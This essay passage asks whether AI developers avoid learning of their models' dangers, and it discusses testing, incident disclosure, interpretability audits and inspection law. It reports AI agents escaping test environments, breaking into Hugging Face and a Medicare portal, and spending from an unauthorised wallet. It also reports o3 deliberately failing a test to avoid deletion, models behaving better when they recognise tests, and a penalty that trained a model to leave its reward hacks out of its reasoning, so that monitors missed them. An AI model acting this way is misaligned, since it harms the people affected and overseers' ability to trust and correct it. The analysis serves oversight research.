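Test results depend heavily on how many attempts the model gets. A model that succeeds one time in ten looks weak if it is tested once, but it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Someone trying to break into a network can usually try ten times.

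A developer that relies on a weak test resembles Musselman, the clinic owner, but she had been warned about her source, whereas a developer may honestly not know that its test is weak. Stein-Perlman picked these examples because they were bad, so they don't show how common the problem is. Google DeepMind corrected its own score upwards, which a company hoping for a low score would be unlikely to do. Anthropic said that its scores and METR's were not directly comparable. Meta's conclusion that its model lacked dangerous hacking abilities turned out to be true, although its tests had not shown this.

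The developers also published results that made them look bad. OpenAI reported that its o3 model matched or beat human experts on three biology tests, without explaining why the model was safe to release. Stein-Perlman doubts that such results affect companies' decisions much. If so, that is a serious criticism of the companies, but it weakens the charge that they avoid testing to preserve deniability, because they don't need to avoid results that have no consequences for them.

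A 2026 dispute over OpenAI's safety framework fits the charge better. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, OpenAI argued that the framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour only if a model could also work on its own over long periods. OpenAI said it had no robust way to measure that ability. It called the framework's wording ambiguous, but two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that it was not. OpenAI's reading gives a company a reason not to develop the measurement, since a positive result would require the safeguards. Nothing in the dispute shows that OpenAI put off developing it on purpose.

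### Using models first and testing them later

Developers' staff often use a model before its safety tests are finished. The non-profit METR objected in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that most companies' safety policies concentrate on public release. Before then, thieves can steal a model, employees can misuse it, and it may pursue goals that nobody intended while it works inside the company. METR wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before they allow widespread internal use.

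This timing looks more like a habit from other industries than an attempt to stay ignorant. Carmakers crash-test a car before they sell it, and an unsold car in the factory harms nobody. An AI model can cause harm before its release, and the habit has been harder to defend since METR pointed this out in January 2025.

Outside testers have little time to make up for this. In the summer of 2026, some told Axios that they now got days instead of weeks with a model before release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Several testers often share one connection to the model and soon reach its usage limit. Companies also grant access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side", according to a former METR researcher.

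Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed the policies of seven leading developers, found that none fully protected independent researchers, and attributed this to companies' fear of exposing flaws in their products. Some companies suspended researchers who had reported flaws. The review is good evidence about the policies but weaker evidence about the motive. A ban on tricking a model into breaking its rules obstructs researchers, but a company that didn't fear research would still want the ban as grounds to remove real attackers.

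How a company treats its own researchers might be more informative. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It gave no details, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The researchers feared that the firings would make colleagues less willing to speak up, which could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate.

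### Meta's research on its users

The closest corporate parallel comes from social media. In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on court filings by American school districts suing Meta, which owns Facebook. According to the filings, Meta began a study in 2020 called Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The school districts alleged that Meta then called off further work and kept the findings to itself, even though some of its researchers thought they were valid. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed.

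Meta's reply has some merit, because people who have read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it, and researchers can't control for that with a placebo. But a flawed study with a worrying result is normally a reason to run a better study. If executives suspected harm and cancelled the work so that nobody could confirm it, they took the kind of deliberate step that *Global-Tech* requires for willful blindness. If they already believed the result, they knew about the harm and concealed it.

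Other allegations concern the use of lawyers in research. In September 2025 the Washington Post reported on documents that four current and former Meta employees had given to Congress. Meta had changed its rules for sensitive research soon after a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal studies in 2021. It suggested that researchers could involve lawyers in their work, so that attorney-client privilege would protect the research from opponents in court, and could describe their findings in vaguer terms. Meta said the employees had used a few examples to create a false narrative. It added that since 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including the safety of young people, in its virtual-reality division.

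A developer could run its AI tests under privilege in the same way. Privilege covers confidential communications with a lawyer to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts. A plaintiff's lawyer who couldn't obtain the report could still ask an engineer under oath what the model was able to do. A company that tests under privilege therefore learns the results but tries to control who else does. Privilege might even encourage testing, because a company worried about disclosure could commission a test it would otherwise have skipped. The arrangement would do harm if the lawyers kept the results from the people who decide whether to release the model, since those people could then truthfully say they hadn't known.

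Haugen's leak embarrassed Meta by exposing research the company had chosen to do. Executives at an AI company could conclude from this, as from Amazon's scan, that it is safer not to check.

### What OpenAI found and published

OpenAI's disclosures in the autumn of 2026 are the best evidence against the charge. By 16 October it had published 19 cases in which its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, did things that nobody had authorised. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes two of them. One agent got round a block on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and spent money from it to finish a task. In both cases OpenAI published the embarrassing detail that the model had questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical, and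 then carried on.

American law did not require most of this. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the US so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". The last four cases may be an exception, because by then the White House had ordered AI companies to disclose the incidents they knew about.

OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and worse about pressing ahead with tasks without asking permission. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in late September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". A company that wanted to stay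 ignorant would not have run those tests, or would have stopped after the first bad results.

This is strong evidence about OpenAI in September 2026, but much weaker evidence about other developers, or about OpenAI earlier in the year. By September the company's agents had kept it in the news all summer, and another scandal could have harmed it far more than a delayed launch. Its record was also mixed. In August it dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups (OECD, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, 2026).

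### Not looking and not telling

Most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. Late discovery is a different failure from late disclosure, because a company that doesn't look for incidents may not know about them, but it can't claim ignorance once it has found them.

OpenAI failed to look for the break-in that METR investigated. Its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. One of OpenAI's security engineers said its staff didn't realise the models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face announced in July that it had been hacked (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If the staff already knew about the first escape, they had good reason to watch for another. CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models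 intensifies* reports that OpenAI found more escapes when it then reviewed its tests.

OpenAI failed to disclose an incident involving a German wiki, in which its agents made more than 15,000 edits to a coding forum. OpenAI learned of this weeks before the press did, and later said it had chosen not to disclose the incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

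| Incident in 2026 | When the developer found out | When it told others | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | After the victim announced the hack | July | Not looking |
| OpenAI agents edit a German wiki | Weeks before press reports | After press reports | Not telling |
| Three OpenAI incidents in June | August or September | October | Mostly not looking |
| Anthropic agent sends police a false murder tip | Apparently months later, from old logs | Months after the incident | Mostly not looking |
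| GPT-6.1 Astra does badly in tests | Before release | September | Neither |

The breach of an Australian government portal is harder to classify. In June an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and the government heard about it only in September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". An OpenAI executive, Jason Kwon, later apologised to members of parliament, according to White, in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. OpenAI could not have reported the breach before somebody there noticed it, so to judge whether the three-month gap was concealment, we would need to know when the first employee learned of it and how long the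 company then waited.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a company failed to detect an incident or chose not to report it. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* warns that there may have been much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

The distinction also matters because a remedy for one failure can make the other worse. The White House ordered companies to disclose any *known* incidents. Australia is also considering a reporting duty, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026). If such a duty begins only when a company knows about an incident, the company has a reason not to read its agents' logs. The American law on reporting child abuse images gives companies the same reason not to scan for them.

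### Speed, cost and poor methods

Companies that have no wish to stay ignorant may still test too little, for at least three reasons.

The simplest explanation for limited testing is the pressure to release quickly. Competing developers release models every few weeks, and a test that takes a month can delay a launch by a month. That pressure explains why reports arrived late and why outside testers got days instead of weeks, but it doesn't explain why a company would leave a test undone after the launch, when the deadline has passed.

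Cost better explains why outside testers skip tests than why developers do. The head of one testing company told Axios that a realistic hacking test would need details of unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. That is a lot for a small testing company but very little for a developer with billions in funding. Some of the neglected checks were cheap. OpenAI's agents had already written out their reasoning, and software could have searched it for words such as "ethical" or "permission". After the incidents, Forlini reports, OpenAI extended its monitoring for misbehaviour to all of its evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by reward). It did this within a few months, so the earlier gap was probably not due to cost alone.

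Poor methods are a better excuse for skipping some tests than others. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that evaluators can probably outperform amateur attackers but may not match a government's hackers. A developer might reasonably doubt that such a test is worth much. Tests can also cause harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety test. Anthropic's models broke into outside companies in three cases, which Anthropic blamed on a contractor that had set up the tests wrongly. But immature methods don't explain why a company wouldn't read its own logs.

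A company can have several of these reasons at once, and a manager who doesn't want to know the results can always cite a deadline. We can therefore infer little about motive from late reports or weak tests. Suppose a developer is equally likely to be avoiding bad results or merely rushed, and that 80% of avoiders and 60% of rushed companies publish their safety reports late. A late report then raises the probability of avoidance only from 50% to 57%.

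Suppose a court obtains an email in which a manager refuses a cheap test because the result could come out in a lawsuit. If 20% of companies that deliberately avoid testing have such an email in their files and only 1% of rushed companies do, finding one raises the probability of deliberate avoidance from 50% to 95%. Searching the files and finding none lowers it only to 45%, because most avoiders would have been careful not to put their reasons in writing. The percentages are invented, but the example shows why the evidence published so far, which mostly concerns late reports, weak tests and unread logs, can't establish or refute the charge.

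### The records that would settle it

The most helpful records would be lists of tests that staff proposed and managers refused, the reasons people gave at the time, and the names of those who received test results.

A company's refusal to run a test is most revealing if the test was quick, cheap and well established, because that removes the innocent explanations. If the company ran the same test a month after the launch, it was probably in a hurry. If staff proposed the test several times and a manager told them to stop raising it in writing, that would look much more like avoidance. Reasons people wrote down before anything went wrong are better evidence than reasons a spokesperson gives afterwards.

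The names of the people who received test results matter because a company can keep information from those who need it, as Pentalpha did with its patent lawyer. An AI developer could do something similar by sending bad results to its lawyers and only a summary to the executives who approve the launch. A list of recipients would reveal this even if nobody had written down a motive.

For OpenAI, the most useful record would show why its monitoring did not cover all of its training and evaluation traffic before the summer of 2026. If engineers had asked for full coverage and a manager had refused because they expected it to uncover misbehaviour, that would be close to willful blindness. If the engineers were still building the software, or nobody had thought to ask for full coverage, OpenAI might still have been negligent, but it would not have been trying to avoid finding out about misbehaviour.

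## Is leaving a model's internals and reasoning unexamined a form of avoidance?

A developer can run every test its staff propose and still ignore evidence in the reasoning a model writes out as it works and in the numerical values inside the model. Whether ignoring this evidence counts as avoidance depends first on what the developer would learn from examining it.

### What auditors can find

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue an aim that it would not reveal. Developers often train models using a reward model, a second program that scores their answers. Marks and colleagues trained their model on invented documents about mistakes that reward models make, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these mistakes. The model also exploited others that appeared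 only in the documents. Four teams who knew nothing about this training then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model.

Three teams had access to the model's internal values and training data, and all three found its hidden aim. Their methods included carefully chosen prompts, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal values down into patterns that people can often recognise. The fourth team could only send the model messages, as a customer would, and did not find the aim.

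The result suggests that access matters, but one unsuccessful team is weak evidence. The result doesn't show how much interpretability contributed either, because the successful teams also had the training data, which contained the invented documents.

A larger experiment was less encouraging about interpretability. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to one country, in 56 models and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model and could make ten guesses about what was wrong. It succeeded in 35.5% of investigations using ordinary chat alone. The best tool had another AI model write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, which raised the success rate to 58% without looking inside the model.

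Tools that read or altered the models' internal values raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models, but they helped little on harder ones and sometimes made the agent do worse. One tool, meant to make the suspect model more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. Sometimes a tool produced good evidence, but the agent failed to use it or couldn't distinguish it from noise. Human experts might do better with the same tools.

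Both experiments used behaviours that researchers had planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can vary a lot with how researchers plant the behaviour, and that it is unclear whether the results carry over to behaviour that arises by itself.

### A finding that Anthropic revised

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed study of misbehaviour that nobody deliberately induced. Its model Claude Mythos 5 was doing a hacking exercise against a fictional company. The instructions said it had no internet access, but someone had set up the exercise wrongly and the model could get online. It uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed the program, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

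In July 2026 Anthropic described this and two similar incidents as closer to operational failures than to bad behaviour by the models, because the models' written reasoning regularly described the internet as a simulation. It later withdrew that judgment and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on the model's statements.

Most of the reasons for the change came from experiments on the text. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, the copies classed 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly classed about 1% of it that way. The researchers also reran the incident from just before the model committed to the upload, adding signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that its target might be real 88% of the time, up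 from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before.

Interpretability evidence also supported the new finding. One tool turns a model's internal numerical values into a short description in ordinary language. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated, the tool's description indicated that it was real. Anthropic considered this evidence inconclusive by itself, partly because the tool's descriptions can contain made-up details.

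The case also shows a weakness in reading a model's reasoning. Anthropic tested one of its newer monitoring programs, which reads reasoning after the event, and found that it would not have caught Mythos 5. The monitor also accepted the model's repeated statements that the internet was simulated.

### When a model recognises the test

Developers could do without examining a model's internals and reasoning if tests of its behaviour were reliable, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien describes a chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 found a note saying that models with high scores would be deleted. It worked out the right answers and then deliberately submitted a failing set.

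Models also don't reliably mention that they have noticed a test. O'Brien cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute for Claude Opus 4.6, which could identify tests 80% of the time but mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%.

A small experiment suggests that a model may cheat much less when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the model cheated in 7%. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and the headline comparison uses a single task. If the result holds up, a developer whose tests are easy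 to recognise could underestimate cheating by a factor of about five.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Anthropic rebuilt the PyPI incident as a simulation and ran newer models through it. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time, always after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right about that, the test can't show what they would do to a real target.

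Internal readings might help here, since they don't depend on what the model mentions. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic used them to review safety-test transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, the readings linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result. That estimate matters because a model that behaves more carefully in tests is much more worrying than one that only remarks on them.

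### Does a developer who knows this believe the worst?

Developers know about the problem. OpenAI has written that models' awareness of being tested "has already influenced the results" of behavioural tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

A developer can doubt a test without believing it highly probable that the model is dangerous, which is the belief *Global-Tech* requires. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model would sabotage its users' work. If a test catches 90% of such models and never raises a false alarm, a pass lowers the chance to about 0.5%. If most such models recognise the test and it catches only 20% of them, a pass lowers the chance to about 4%. The developer has then learned almost nothing from the test, but a 4% chance is still far from a high probability.

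After the hacking incidents, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its 5.1 models raised the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from very low to low. If Anthropic sincerely holds that view, it is less certain than it was, but it does not believe catastrophe is probable.

A developer could more easily believe a narrower fact, that its model behaves better when it recognises a test. Results like peralice's might well lead someone to think this highly probable. That belief would matter most if the developer told customers or a regulator that its test scores described the model's normal behaviour, and avoided a quick comparison that might show otherwise. peralice made such a comparison in a couple of days, although telling a model that it is being tested is only a rough substitute for finding out whether it had already worked that out.

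The duty to inform oneself that Sarch describes begins at serious suspicion, so it can apply well before a developer believes its suspicions are true. But the case against Musselman, the clinic owner, depended on her having better sources of information available, and interpretability may not yet give developers one.

### Training the evidence away

A model's written reasoning is useful only as long as it reflects what the model is doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally damaged a model's written reasoning. Google meant to penalise reward hacks, which are shortcuts that get a model a good score without properly doing the task. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test questions and prints the expected answers. But the penalty also applied to what the model wrote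 in its reasoning.

Over the run, words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, but the model did not become more honest. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46.

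The run was small and was not part of any model that Google released. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is a much more likely cause of the change than training in general.

Training makes high-scoring behavior more common. Suppose a shortcut earns 10 points, an honest attempt earns 4 on average, and the scoring program deducts 8 whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut. A shortcut the model mentions then earns only 2 points, less than an honest attempt, while one it doesn't mention still earns 10. Training can therefore favor unmentioned shortcuts even if nobody at the company intends this and the model has no wish to hide anything.

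Other developers have made the same kind of mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the scoring software in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected two earlier models, one of which was also affected by a separate, much smaller error. Redwood, a non-profit AI safety group, speculates that staff could have noticed the larger problem in a few hours by reading 100 random samples of the scoring software's input. At a rate of 8%, the chance that all 100 samples would be clean is about one in 4,000. The smaller error affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, so the same check would almost certainly have missed it.

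Redwood praised OpenAI in that article for apparently avoiding the mistake. OpenAI later reported making the same mistake, though its analysis suggested that the model's reasoning had not become less informative. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. So the damage probably depends on how strong the penalty is and how often it applies.

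None of these accidents was willful blindness, because nobody chose them. Repeating one after a warning can be careless, but Redwood notes that Anthropic hadn't made protecting written reasoning a top priority because its safety claims didn't rely much on it.

However, if a manager who had read Google's figures ordered such a penalty because the reasoning kept mentioning shortcuts and a court might one day see it, that would be much closer to a deliberate step than leaving the reasoning unread. Unread reasoning can still be read later. Anthropic found a fourth hacking incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first search had missed. If training had removed the relevant reasoning, a later search would have had less to find. Redwood adds that developers may use one model's reasoning to start training the next, which could teach the new model to leave out the same things.

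The manager resembles an engineer who programs a crawler to strip the clinic's name from every stolen photograph. Both take an action, so a prosecutor would not have to argue over whether merely failing to look counts as avoidance. The manager's beliefs would still matter. A manager who already knew about the shortcuts would be hiding knowledge, not avoiding it. One who sincerely expected the penalty to stop the shortcuts would be doing neither, and that expectation was natural before these results but is harder to hold now. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* also warns that changes in training may make reasoning less useful for monitoring.

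A developer can also lose this evidence through a design choice made for other reasons. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it do some of its reasoning outside the text it writes. If OpenAI adopted the technique to make the model more capable, losing some readable reasoning is a side effect. OpenAI could be reckless if it foresaw that loss, but this would not show that it wanted to stay ignorant.

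### An unproven instrument

There is a good argument that developers do nothing wrong by leaving a model's internals unexamined. People don't blame a hospital for not using an experimental scanner with an unknown error rate. A wrong reading of a model's internals could lead a developer to scrap a sound model or, worse, to trust a dangerous one. In Yaffe's calculation, a tool's false positives gave people a partial excuse for not using it, and a tool that reports things that aren't there will produce false positives.

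Interpretability also takes a lot of work and covers very little. Anthropic scanned the text of roughly 481 million transcripts for incidents like the one involving Mythos 5, but it closely examined model internals in only a few transcripts that it already knew were bad. It has not yet studied the fourth incident in the same depth. A developer would first have to know which transcripts to examine this closely.

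This argument is convincing for internals at the end of 2026, but it doesn't excuse leaving written reasoning unread. *CoT Monitoring*, a March 2025 OpenAI paper, found that an ordinary language model spotted shortcuts in coding tasks much better when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. Reading is also practical on a large scale. In Anthropic's search, a first scan for signs of internet access narrowed the 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those.

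A model's reasoning can reveal the motives behind its good behaviour. In an example from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, a model was told not to use code for its calculations. It considered breaking the rule, reasoned that a monitor would see the code, and decided to obey. A test of its behaviour would have recorded only that it followed the rule.

The lack of a good instrument doesn't make it safe to go ahead, either. Like the team lead with her archive, a developer that doubts its tests and has nothing better can hold back, for example by limiting what the model is allowed to do.

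The excuse for not examining internals will weaken if researchers establish how often the tools are wrong, especially about behaviour that researchers did not plant themselves. Anthropic has started to do this by comparing results with control text. Internal signs of uncertainty appeared at 11.6% of the points it checked in sentences where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, and at 8.2% in similar control text. A developer that saw only the first number could easily read too much into it. Until such error rates are known for many tools and models, nobody can sensibly apply Perrier's formula for how quickly and reliably a company could establish a fact.

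The cost of auditing may fall sooner. The investigator in *AuditBench* was a small AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, working without human help, so a developer could repeat such an audit on every new version. Anthropic already publishes measurements of test awareness taken from the internals of successive models, and if other developers follow, one that publishes none will have to explain why. But companies can all adopt a bad tool, so a record of success would count for more than wide use. Suppose one developer's internal measurements had repeatedly predicted misbehaviour that its ordinary tests missed. A competitor that knew this, had the same tool working and switched it off before testing a model it already suspected could no longer claim that the tool was unproven.

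## How much inspection is enough?

A person looking at one picture per second, without sleeping, would need about 185 years to see everything that LAION-5B linked to. No duty to inform oneself can demand that much, so the duty needs a limit. That limit should depend on how strong the suspicion is, how much harm is at stake, how much effort it takes to look, and how reliably the method finds the problem. Someone who strongly suspects something terrible and has an easy, accurate check has no excuse for not using it. A vague worry about a minor fault may require nothing, especially if only a slow and unreliable search could settle it.

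### The barge and the radio

American negligence law has a formula for deciding which precautions people owe others. Judge Learned Hand set it out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), after a barge loaded with flour broke loose in New York harbour and sank. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, and the court had to decide whether the owner should have kept him aboard. Under Hand's formula, an owner who omits a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it, *B*, is less than the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss it would cause, *L*.

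Hand had reasoned similarly in 1932 about tugboats that had no working radio receivers. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recounts that going without one was common practice at the time. The court still found fault, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. The case closely parallels inspection, since a radio would only have warned the crews of the storm. It also suggests that a developer can't excuse not scanning its data by pointing out that its competitors don't scan theirs.

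An attendant on a barge can prevent harm directly, but an inspection prevents it only if it finds the problem and the company acts on the finding. If an inspection has a chance *d* of finding the problem, and the company acts on what it finds, the inspection prevents *d* × *P* × *L* of expected harm.

Suppose the team lead with the archive of scraped text thinks there is a 10% chance that it contains therapists' notes, and that using them would do $2 million of harm. Reading a small sample would cost $500 and would reveal the notes 90% of the time if present. Reading the sample would prevent $180,000 of expected harm, so she owes it to the patients to do so. If the sample is clean, the chance that the archive contains notes falls to about 1.1%, and the remaining expected harm to about $22,000. Having staff read the whole archive would cost $300,000, so under the formula she doesn't have to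 do it.

The formula works less well for willful blindness because it doesn't include suspicion or avoidance. A lead who never wondered about the archive fails it just as badly as one who ordered her staff not to open the files. And if the only available check costs $300,000 and would prevent $200,000 of harm, skipping it is not negligent under the formula, even for a manager who skips it so that she can deny knowing.

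The numbers are also easy to manipulate. A developer that has never looked at its data can choose a low figure for *P* and then use that figure to justify not looking. Published audits of similar data are a better starting point than the developer's own impression. A developer might also inflate *B* by including every consequence of a bad finding. The work of scanning the data and removing what the scan finds belongs in *B*, but compensation for victims does not, because it is part of the harm and the developer would only be avoiding paying for it.

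### What a clean sample proves

When a dataset is too large to read in full, a reviewer can open a random sample. If a fraction *r* of the items are bad, the chance that a sample of *n* items contains no bad ones is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A reviewer who finds no bad items can therefore be 95% confident that the rate of bad items in the dataset is below about 3/*n*.

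A reviewer who finds no examples of a problem in 10,000 random pictures can conclude only that its rate is probably below 0.03%. In LAION-5B, a rate of 0.03% would be almost 1.8 million pictures. For each of three problems from earlier audits, the table shows how many random items a reviewer would need to open to have a 95% chance of finding at least one example.

| Problem | How common | Random items needed |
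|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning exposed to the scoring software | 8 in 100 | 36 |
| Job applications in CommonPool | About 1 in 16,000 | 48,000 |
| Suspected abuse images in LAION-5B | About 1 in 1.8 million | 5.4 million |

The last row uses Thiel's count of 3,226 suspected items in LAION-5B. That count is best treated as a minimum, since his search could miss dead links and uncatalogued images. If the true number was five times higher, which was his highest guess, a sample of 1.1 million would be enough. If only the 1,008 items that outside experts validated were abuse images, the sample would need to be about 17 million.

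On any of these figures, a modest random sample of LAION-5B would almost certainly have contained no abuse images. Thiel found them mainly by hash matching, a method suited to finding such images. LAION's own scores for explicit content could also have narrowed the search. If the 1% of pictures with the highest scores contained 90% of the abuse images, a random sample from that 1% would need only about 60,000 pictures, not 5.4 million.

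A duty to inspect therefore has to specify a method as well as an amount of effort. If the law had required LAION to have people open a million random pictures, they would have had a 58% chance of finding nothing, and LAION could still have said truthfully that it had complied. But random samples, unlike targeted checks, can turn up problems nobody suspected. A sensible rule would require a random sample to catch common but unexpected problems and a targeted check for each suspicion.

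The same arithmetic applies to tests of a model's behaviour. If an agent behaves well in 300 test runs, its rate of misbehaviour is probably below 1%. An agent that carries out a million tasks a day could still misbehave nearly 10,000 times a day. The 1% limit also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave better when it detects a test.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that the law require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their safety claims. For example, a developer that calls a model safe because it failed a set of hacking tests is assuming that the developer has thought of all the relevant ways to do harm, that a model which fails the tests would also fail at a real attack, and that the testers drew out the model's full abilities. Outside experts would review the justifications, and development would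 stop if they were inadequate.

This would avoid writing into law a test that might be out of date within a year. But Barnett and Thiergart admit that nobody can currently justify many of the assumptions, especially for models that might cause harm on their own. Taken literally, the rule could halt all work on the most capable models, which some supporters may want but most legislatures probably don't. Publishing the assumptions would be useful even without the automatic halt, because a developer that had written down its reasons for trusting a weak test could not easily claim later that it had never considered the weakness.

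### Describing data without opening it

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training data. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce this requirement on 2 August 2026, according to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a guide by the law firm Cooley. Amendments in July 2026 postponed many of the Act's other duties, but the National Law Review notes that they did not delay the rules for general-purpose models.

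The European Commission, in its template for the summary, asks developers to list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by how much content each supplied. A developer can compile that list from its crawler's logs without opening any of the scraped files. Outsiders can still use the list to check the named sites for problems.

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, addresses the contents of datasets more directly. Developers of generative AI systems available to Californians must post a summary of their datasets that covers twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) lists some of them, including where the data came from, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information.

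A developer that has scraped the web can safely answer "yes" to the questions about copyright and personal information without inspecting its data. It would need to inspect the data only to answer "no". But once it has publicly answered "yes", even without checking, it can't later claim that it never suspected the data contained personal information. It can still say that it didn't know about any particular patient or passport.

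Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, arguing among other things that it would have to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, and xAI appealed. In its guide to the case, *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, the advocacy group CAIDP expected a ruling from the Ninth Circuit before the end of 2026. The law has no penalty of its own, so the state would have to enforce it through its general consumer protection laws.

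### Rules that require testing

The EU AI Act's strictest inspection requirements apply to the most capable models, which it calls models with "systemic risk". As Kierans and colleagues explain, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, reduce the risks it finds, and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Negligence is enough for a fine, so a developer can't escape one by showing that it honestly didn't know what its model could do.

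American states have mostly required developers to publish safety plans and then follow them. California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. The law, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), requires each of these developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

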